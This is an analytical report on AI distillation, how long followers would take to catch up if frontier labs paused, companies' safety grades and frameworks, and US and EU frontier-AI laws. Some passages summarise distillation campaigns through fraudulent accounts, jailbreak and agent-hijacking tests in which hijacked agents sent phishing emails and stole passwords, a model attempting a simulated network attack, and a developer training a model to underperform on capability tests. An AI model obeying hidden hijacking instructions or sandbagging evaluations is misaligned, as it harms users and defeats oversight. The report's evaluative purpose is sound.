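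In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that distillation helps most when a developer enters a new domain, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams that build fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. If so, followers could learn a good deal from older models even if the leaders released nothing new.

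A new American company can legally distil from open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that some American capabilities may therefore reach new American companies through China.

### The campaigns against Claude

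In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
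| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic says it identified the developers from technical data about the requests, some of which matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

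Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in all. That is plenty, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion in a comparable stage of training. But he thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He also thinks that working out how to use the rest is itself a research problem, because some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse.

Anthropic concluded that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it didn't publish a measurement of how large that part is. The company supports chip controls and used the claim to argue that fast Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

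In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

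A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more than 300 documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is now common in Chinese industry, but they cannot show what the same models would have achieved without it.

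Nobody has measured distillation's share of the catch-up.

Experts disagree about how much distillation from Claude contributed to Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thinks it was clearly part of the model's success but nowhere near all of it, and that the distillation was probably largely from Fable. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3, and in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he says all such distillation contributed to a relatively small degree at most. Lambert is probably right about the timing, since Fable reached the public only weeks before K3. Mowshowitz also notes that K3's preliminary ECI score was right on the existing Chinese trend, so there was no sudden jump to attribute to Fable.

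Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, as Z.ai's GLM-5 often did in tests by Andon Labs. Denain and Wu give this little weight as evidence of copying, because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

The Zyphra researcher expects that Chinese developers would slow down only a little if they lost access to American models. They could pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American developers do through data companies, although this is slower and more expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have their own data.

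### How long the gap would take to close

The share is unknown, but an example can show how much it matters. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Suppose followers gain 14 points a year, which is close to the recent pace of both groups in Epoch AI's data. The closed frontier rose from 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 159.4 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or 13 points a year. Open models also gained about 13 points a year between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

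Let *G* be the gap and *v* the normal speed of both groups. The leaders slow to a fraction *k* of that speed. A share *s* of the followers' speed comes from the leaders and shrinks along with theirs. The followers then move at *v*(1 − *s*) + *vsk* and the leaders at *vk*, so the time in years until they meet is

*T* = *G* / [*v*(1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)]

Dividing Epoch AI's average of 8 points by its average of four months gives a second, faster pace of 24 points a year. The table shows the time in months at both paces.

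| What the leaders do | Share of followers' speed that comes from leaders | 14 points a year | 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | None | 7 | 4 |
| Go at half speed | None | 14 | 8 |
| Halt | Half | 14 | 8 |
| Go at half speed | Half | 27 | 16 |

The faster pace may be too high, since Epoch AI's stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which implies 16 points a year. The slower pace could be wrong too. If the count starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in July 2025 instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, open models gained only 8 points a year and would need a year to reach leaders who had stopped.

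AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* independently estimates that China is four to eight months behind the US but would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Under the formula, a one-year catch-up means the share *s* is two-thirds if the lead is four months and one-third if it is eight. The project doesn't explain how it arrived at a year, so its estimate shows only that one half is a reasonable value to try.

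Anthropic delayed its pretraining by six weeks. If every leading developer had stopped completely for that long, followers would have gained between 0.8 and 2.8 points, closing 10% to 35% of the gap. The actual effect must be smaller, because only Anthropic delayed, and its research continued.

The formula wrongly assumes that followers lose the leaders' help as soon as the leaders stop. In practice, followers could keep learning from models already on sale, and this help would run out gradually as they caught up. If it shrank in proportion to the gap, followers who got half their speed from the leaders would reach a halted frontier in about nine and a half months instead of 14. If the leaders slowed to half speed instead, the gap would halve about every nine and a half months but never fully close, because the followers' own speed would only equal the leaders'.

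This version also explains how followers can stay a few months behind for years, since the further behind they fall, the more they have to copy. But a steady lag doesn't prove that followers depend on leaders. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has too, and two independent groups whose budgets grew equally fast would produce the same pattern.

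### What happened when GPT-4 was the frontier

The closest thing to a past slowdown came after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues write that the leaders' released models improved little on the tests of the time over the next 18 months, because OpenAI was mainly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. They averaged each model's scores on four of those tests, with the best result on each set to 100. Llama 2, the best open model of mid-2023, averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek's open model V3 averaged 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

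The followers caught up almost completely but did not take the lead. OpenAI had been developing reasoning models in private and released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek followed again four months later with its own reasoning model.

This is only one case, and the old tests were becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. OpenAI's research also hadn't slowed down. If it had, a follower might have released the first reasoning model, perhaps much later.

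### Unreleased models and faster research

Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable. If the leaders' best private model is that far ahead of their best public one, their lead is about 4.4 points larger, at 14 points a year. Followers can't distil from the private model because nobody outside the company can use it. If the leaders halted there, followers would need almost 11 months to catch up if they kept their current speed without help, or 21 months if half that speed had come from the leaders.

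The best outside evidence on private progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

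One of METR's measures was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months later.

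AI-assisted research could greatly widen the lead, because the leaders have better models for research and many more chips to run them on. If the leaders now gain 28 points a year and the followers still gain 14, a gap of 8 points grows to 22 in a year. Epoch AI wrote in April that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that it expected this to change within a few years. METR's estimate suggests that the change came sooner.

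Followers could also get the speed-up, since they can use released models and their own open ones to write code and run experiments. If they get the same boost some months later, their lag in months stays the same while the gap in points grows. A seven-month lag is about 8 points when progress runs at 14 points a year, and about 16 points when it runs at 28. A halt by the leaders would then gain no more time than before, because the followers would close the larger gap at the higher speed.

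What "half speed" means depends on which of these is happening. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic at half speed would return to its pace of 2024 and 2025. Followers that had not sped up would not narrow the gap, and the table's 14 months would be far too short.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. The company evidently thinks its rivals could learn a lot from how it works, even without access to its models. This is a reason to doubt that stopping distillation alone would end the followers' dependence on the leaders.

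### Slowing releases or slowing training

If the leaders kept training but released less, followers would have to learn from older models while the leaders' unreleased models kept improving. *America First* suggests that American companies could do this to slow the spread of new capabilities and still keep their lead. But it would not address Amodei's main worry, which is AI speeding up AI research inside the companies.

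The opposite policy is to stop training and keep releasing finished models. Followers would then have better models to copy for a few months while the leaders trained nothing new. Anthropic has combined the two policies by delaying pretraining and holding back some models. This gives followers less to copy, but Anthropic loses some sales.

One proposal from AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only once it was about nine months old. The public would then usually get a new model before its developer could use it for research, which the project considers an advantage because society would have time to respond. But a foreign developer with access to the model, legal or not, could use it for research months before the company that made it. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is too short for this to matter much. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggested,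 could matter if companies released their models early in that period.

American developers can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their model weights, so AI Futures Project argues that if they race ahead, China might get the most capable models almost immediately. If the leaders paused and used the time to improve security, they could have a longer lead at the most dangerous stage.

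Watching followers during a real slowdown would be the most direct test of how much they depend on the leaders, but the result would probably take a year or more to become clear. At 14 points a year, the best open model should gain 3.5 points in three months if followers need no help, and about half that if half their speed comes from the leaders. Those two outcomes differ by less than 2 points, while Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 alone spans 11 points, from 148 to 159.

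Embedded evaluators could help measure progress that AI companies haven't made public. Every few months, METR could publish how many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) separate each company's best internal model from its best released one. This would reveal very little about the companies' methods.

A training experiment would show sooner how much distillation helps. A developer with a fully open process, such as the Olmo team, could post-train the same base model twice, once with answers from the leading closed models and once without, and spend the same amount on each. It would be hard to keep AI-written text out of the second version's training data, because the web is full of AI-written reasoning. If leaving out the leaders' answers lowered the final score by 2 ECI points, distillation would be worth less than two months of progress at 14 points a year.

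## Whether new companies ignore safety norms

A follower that catches up is less of a threat if it is as careful as the company it catches. Outsiders can partly check this, because some precautions are visible. A developer can publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. It can let outsiders test a model before release, and report its own safety tests when the model comes out. It can also train or filter its models so that they refuse to help with serious crimes, and it can support pacing. Most of these practices began as voluntary promises, though laws now require some of them.

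### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

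The table also lists each company's founding year and the score of one of its recent models on HELM Safety, a Stanford set of five tests for harmful, deceptive or discriminatory answers. The best possible score is 1.

| Company | Founded | Index score | Safety framework | Outside testing before release | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | yes | yes | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | yes | yes | 0.97 |
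| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | yes | yes | 0.87 |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | yes | yes | no score |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | no | no | 0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | no | none reported | 0.98 |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | yes | none reported | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | no | none reported | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | no | none reported | 0.67 |

The three companies founded in 2023 are the only ones that failed. They average 0.48, compared with 1.67 for the six older companies. One is American, one Chinese and one French, so nationality alone can't explain their grades. Age doesn't fully explain the grades either. Anthropic, the next youngest company, scored highest, and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest companies, scored only slightly higher than xAI.

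The gap had not narrowed since the winter. In the previous *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute thought that recent steps by some trailing companies could help close it. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Z.ai fell from a D to a D−.

These grades measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets little credit, and the institute can't verify what the others report. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades. Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government directs them through regulations and official standards. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which reflects its political position more than its safety precautions.

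The HELM scores show how far a company's documents can differ from its model's behaviour. Alibaba had no framework, but its model scored highest. xAI's model did as well as Google's on the same tests, yet the company got an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images, including images of minors.

Even the leaders ignore some of the practices that the institute looks for. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations. None had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm. OpenAI used several outside testers for GPT-5.5, but told the institute that they finished only after its staff had already been using the model widely.

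### What became of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

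By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. The other six had published neither: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these six include all three Chinese signatories.

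Five of the six are start-ups, but two of them are weak evidence that newcomers ignore safety norms. Inflection and 01.AI had largely dropped out of the race to train the largest models, so a framework would have had little to cover. Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai were still training large models. Mistral had no framework in June 2026, two years after it promised one.

Some small companies did publish safety frameworks. Magic, a coding start-up, has a policy on METR's list, and so does Cohere, which sells models to businesses. However, a published framework is weak evidence that a company takes care. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores cover what the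 documents promise, which may not match what the companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists.

An earlier set of promises had a similar result. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They counted a promise as kept only if the company had published evidence of it by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, although this comparison is a little unfair to Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off.

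Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. They have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so that figure probably understates what they do.

### How newer companies' models behave

Government testers have checked some models directly instead of relying on what developers disclose. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

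CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for other evidence. On HarmBench, the part of Stanford's HELM tests that measures resistance to jailbreaks, the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.68, compared with 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.99 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for Mistral Large. CAISI's tests and HarmBench differ too much to show whether DeepSeek has improved, but it was still behind the two American models in 2026.

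Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that they did not stop K3 from trying to write exploits and attack a simulated company network when testers asked it to. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, and all 32 in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

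The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so these results don't compare how well each company prevents misuse. The network also had no active defenders. But the assessment shows that a company founded in 2023 released a model that would try to take over a small, poorly defended network when asked, and sometimes succeeded.

Better refusals would have given only limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Moonshot later decided to remove hacking data from the training of K3.1 Pro, which is probably a stronger precaution because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills.

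### Late and partial adopters

xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but in March 2025, a month after it released Grok 3, METR still listed its framework as a draft. The version that the index's reviewers graded dates from August 2025, 15 months after the summit. They found some useful thresholds in it, but no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. xAI's own report on Grok 4.1 showed more deception and manipulation than before, and the company released the model anyway. xAI runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but it excludes the model's behaviour.

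xAI was not unusually late. It was about two years old when it had a draft framework, while OpenAI was eight when it published its first in December 2023. But xAI looks worse because the norm already existed by then and its text does little to constrain the company.

Z.ai is harder to classify. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, and it had no framework. Yet it answered the survey, and it let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. The index's reviewers called Z.ai's wider strategy of leaving extreme risks to the government "complete passivity".

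Thinking Machines is the clearest sign that a new company can be willing to slow down. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the lesser-known company Inherent. Both commented in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

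The best-known objections to slowing down came from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, both established companies. Among the younger developers in the index, Mistral probably comes closest to rejecting the idea, since its leaders have consistently played down frontier risks, though that isn't the same as refusing to slow down. Amodei addressed his proposals to frontier companies, so most start-ups could ignore them without refusing anything.

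### Promises that depend on competitors

New companies can also weaken safety norms by giving the leading companies a reason to relax their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough, but it revised the policy in 2026 and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The index's reviewers say that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause.

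Suppose five companies have each promised to keep an important safeguard, and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping it. If the promises are unconditional, an average of 0.5 companies will drop it. If instead the other four follow whenever one company drops the safeguard, the chance that at least one does so is still 41%, but then all five go without it. The average rises to about two companies, four times as many.

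This is a worst case, because OpenAI's clause permits an adjustment but doesn't require one. The clause also concerns high-risk systems, so a start-up a year behind the frontier is unlikely to trigger it. A careless company close to the frontier could trigger it without overtaking anyone.

Companies with such clauses can argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. That worry is reasonable, but the clauses make the companies' promises hard to rely on. As Stelling and colleagues note, several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. A company could limit the damage by stating in advance which safeguards it will keep whatever its rivals do. Altman said something close to this in September, when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify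 recklessness", according to ABC News. OpenAI's framework would be more convincing if it named the measures the company considers it reckless to drop.

### What might make a newcomer comply

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public grading when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. This fits Amodei's account of a race to the top. The effect should be strongest for a newcomer that recruits from Anthropic or OpenAI, where many employees signed the July statement, and weaker for one whose recruits care mainly about speed or pay.

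Investors don't seem to have insisted on much, since xAI raised billions before it had a finished framework.

Mistral's large customers have not made a published safety framework a condition of buying either, though they may have asked for safeguards in private. In May 2026 Airbus announced a five-year partnership with Mistral, which also had contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. Defence work brings in 10–15% of Mistral's revenue. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business".

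Customers have a much better reason to care about hijacking than about misuse. If a hijacked agent gives away a business's passwords, the business suffers the loss, so it should be willing to pay for protection. But when a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. The analysis of the July attack on Hugging Face showed that some customers even prefer weaker safeguards. Market pressure alone should therefore lead newcomers to protect against hijacking well before they do much about misuse.

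### Unwilling or unable

A small company may skip safety precautions because it can't afford them. One way to tell whether cost is the reason is to check whether companies also skip the cheapest precautions, such as bug bounties. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that defeated all of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards in its test, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a similar discovery. Even for Arcee, $25,000 would be about 0.1% of what it spent on its Trinity models. Yet DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no public bug bounty.

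Companies need little more than staff time to write whistleblowing rules and handle complaints. The institute scored these rules from 0 to 10, and the four leading companies got between 4.7 and 5.7. xAI got 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. Newcomers can also easily improve their frameworks on paper by copying existing ones. A company that matched its best-scoring rival on each criterion would score 54% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, three times the median.

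Lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for these gaps, especially at Alibaba and xAI. It is a better excuse for skipping expensive work, such as controlled trials with human participants or a large team that monitors misuse. Skilled staff may be scarcer than money, and a company with 30 people has few to spare. Some companies may also have good internal rules that they haven't published. Mistral, for instance, says it has a formal whistleblowing policy, but outsiders can't read it.

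Outside testing doesn't have to be expensive either. OpenAI reports no financial ties with CAISI, the UK's AISI or METR, all of which have tested its models. A start-up might get similar testing in return for model access and some staff time, but only if the testers have capacity.

A government or foundation could find out more by offering perhaps 20 young developers free testing of their models before release. If most accepted, that would suggest they had skipped tests for lack of money and staff, and paying for more testers would be an easy remedy. If a company with billions of dollars refused, that would be much stronger evidence of indifference than a low grade. Thinking Machines and Reflection would be especially useful to include because both are well funded and neither had trained its own model when the first companies signed at Seoul.

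## What can bind a company that does not agree

A start-up that turns down free safety tests can also ignore a call to slow down. No American law written for AI would stop it from training a model as fast as its money and chips allow. The existing AI laws mostly require large developers to publish their precautions and report accidents, and they exempt many newcomers from most of these requirements.

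### Whom the laws reach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

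New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version covers the same models as California's law. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Illinois is the only state that requires yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

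The EU AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and has no revenue test. The law presumes that a model above that level poses "systemic risk".

| Law | Takes effect | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
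| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and, above the threshold, testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

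The American fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $200 million at November's rental prices, so a first fine would add at most 0.5% to that cost. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale.

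California's definitions are narrow too. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

A developer could also comply fully with SB 53 without slowing down, because the law regulates what companies disclose and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

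### A start-up that trains from scratch

Imagine a start-up with $1 billion from investors and $50 million in yearly revenue. It trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $300 million. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must:

- publish a short report when it releases the model, giving the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company;
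- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- let employees warn the authorities about serious dangers without punishing them.

The start-up doesn't have to write a safety framework, publish risk assessments or disclose how far outsiders tested the model. It also doesn't have to tell the state about risks from using the model internally, which large developers normally do every three months. An analysis that the California Legislature published with the bill describes the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation only for large developers, so the start-up apparently wouldn't face that fine for neglecting the duties it does have.

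A company that never releases its model has even fewer obligations. A developer must publish the release report only when it makes a model available to others, so Safe Superintelligence, which plans no early products, could train far above the threshold without publishing one. It would still have to report incidents and respect whistleblower protections. With no revenue, it would never count as a large developer, however capable its model was.

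The revenue test is harder to escape for a start-up with a rich owner, because California includes the revenue of companies under common control. If the law had applied when xAI trained Grok 3, the revenue of Musk's social network X would have made xAI a large developer. If a fast-growing independent start-up's revenue passes $500 million in March, the full duties don't begin until the following January.

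The EU would require much more of the same company. The start-up would have to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect the weights, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. The start-up could avoid them by staying out of the European market, but it would lose a lot of customers.

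### A start-up that adapts an open model

Suppose a second start-up downloads Inkling, the open-weight model from Thinking Machines, and trains it further on 64 H100 chips for a year. Training Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the start-up adds about 8 × 10²³. The total is roughly an eighth of the American threshold, so the start-up has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The law is less clear when the starting model is larger. California adds together the computing power used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning to decide whether a model is a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The natural reading is that a start-up making small changes to someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer. That reading spares the start-up the burden Sacks complained about, but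 it leaves the duties with the original developer, who may be in Beijing.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally counts as the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Inkling, a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or $7.5 million of computing. The start-up used about a fifth of that amount, so it doesn't take on a provider's duties.

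Under the rule, the more computing went into the original model, the more a company can modify it without becoming a provider. If the original took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could spend up to about $137 million on modifications before it became one. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because removing a model's refusals takes very little training.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

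A fixed compute threshold can become too strict and too lenient at the same time. More companies cross it as budgets grow, but better methods also let developers build models with dangerous capabilities using less compute, so some of those models fall below it.

The projection by Epoch AI of models above 10²⁶ operations illustrates the first problem. Its range is wide:

| Scenario | Models by the start of 2027 | Models by 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
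|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | about $1 trillion |

A model and its post-trained versions count as one in these numbers, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. A regulator that treated each version separately would have many more to review. But one company can train several of the models, and California's revenue test would exempt some developers from most of the paperwork. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

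The second problem matters more for newcomers. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, in two years a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today, for about $2 million. If it improves threefold a year, the developer would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or $23 million. Either way, a start-up could match today's models at the threshold and have no duties in California. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models of the spring, already used only 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold and just short of the European one.

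California's lawmakers wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest remedy is to move the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. In New York, a new state office can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The European Commission has more freedom because it can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, and can apply the stricter duties to a model below that figure if its capabilities are comparable.

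LawAI, a legal research organisation, compares thresholds to speed limits. There is nothing special about 65 miles an hour, but drivers and police need a number, and lawmakers can change it. AI regulators would first have to choose between two goals, because a single threshold can't serve both. To cover only the leading companies, they would have to raise it as training runs grew, by about 4.6 times a year on Epoch AI's median projection. To keep covering a fixed level of danger, they would have to lower it as methods improved.

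A spending threshold, which New York nearly had, would cover well-funded newcomers before they had customers. According to A&O Shearman, the RAISE Act as first signed defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing. The start-up with the $300 million training run would have qualified at once. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, which exempts the same company from the full duties.

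New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That sum buys about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have covered companies using about a fortieth of the main compute threshold. The final definition follows California's, which has no such clause, so New York gave up a way to regulate companies that get close to the frontier cheaply.

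The remaining option is to regulate models by capability. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) says that governments may need a capability threshold as dangerous models come to require less computing. Such a threshold fits the danger best, but nobody knows a model's abilities for certain until after training, so it can govern release more easily than training. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the capability test.

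A sensible compromise would be a low compute threshold that only triggers a short test. For instance, anyone who trained a general model with more than 10²⁴ operations would run it on unpublished hacking and biology tasks under a tester's supervision, and would face further duties only if it scored high. The computing would cost very little (AISI's easier hacking tasks cost $0.28 each with V4 Pro), but government testers would need more staff to supervise the tests.

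### Chips as the control point

A company needs chips to train a large model, even if it arranges its business to stay under a legal threshold. At the speeds assumed earlier, finishing 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months takes about 30,000 H100s. If each needs as much power as the chips in xAI's first Memphis cluster, the site draws about 75 megawatts. Few companies can rent out that much equipment, and a government can require them to ask who their customers are.

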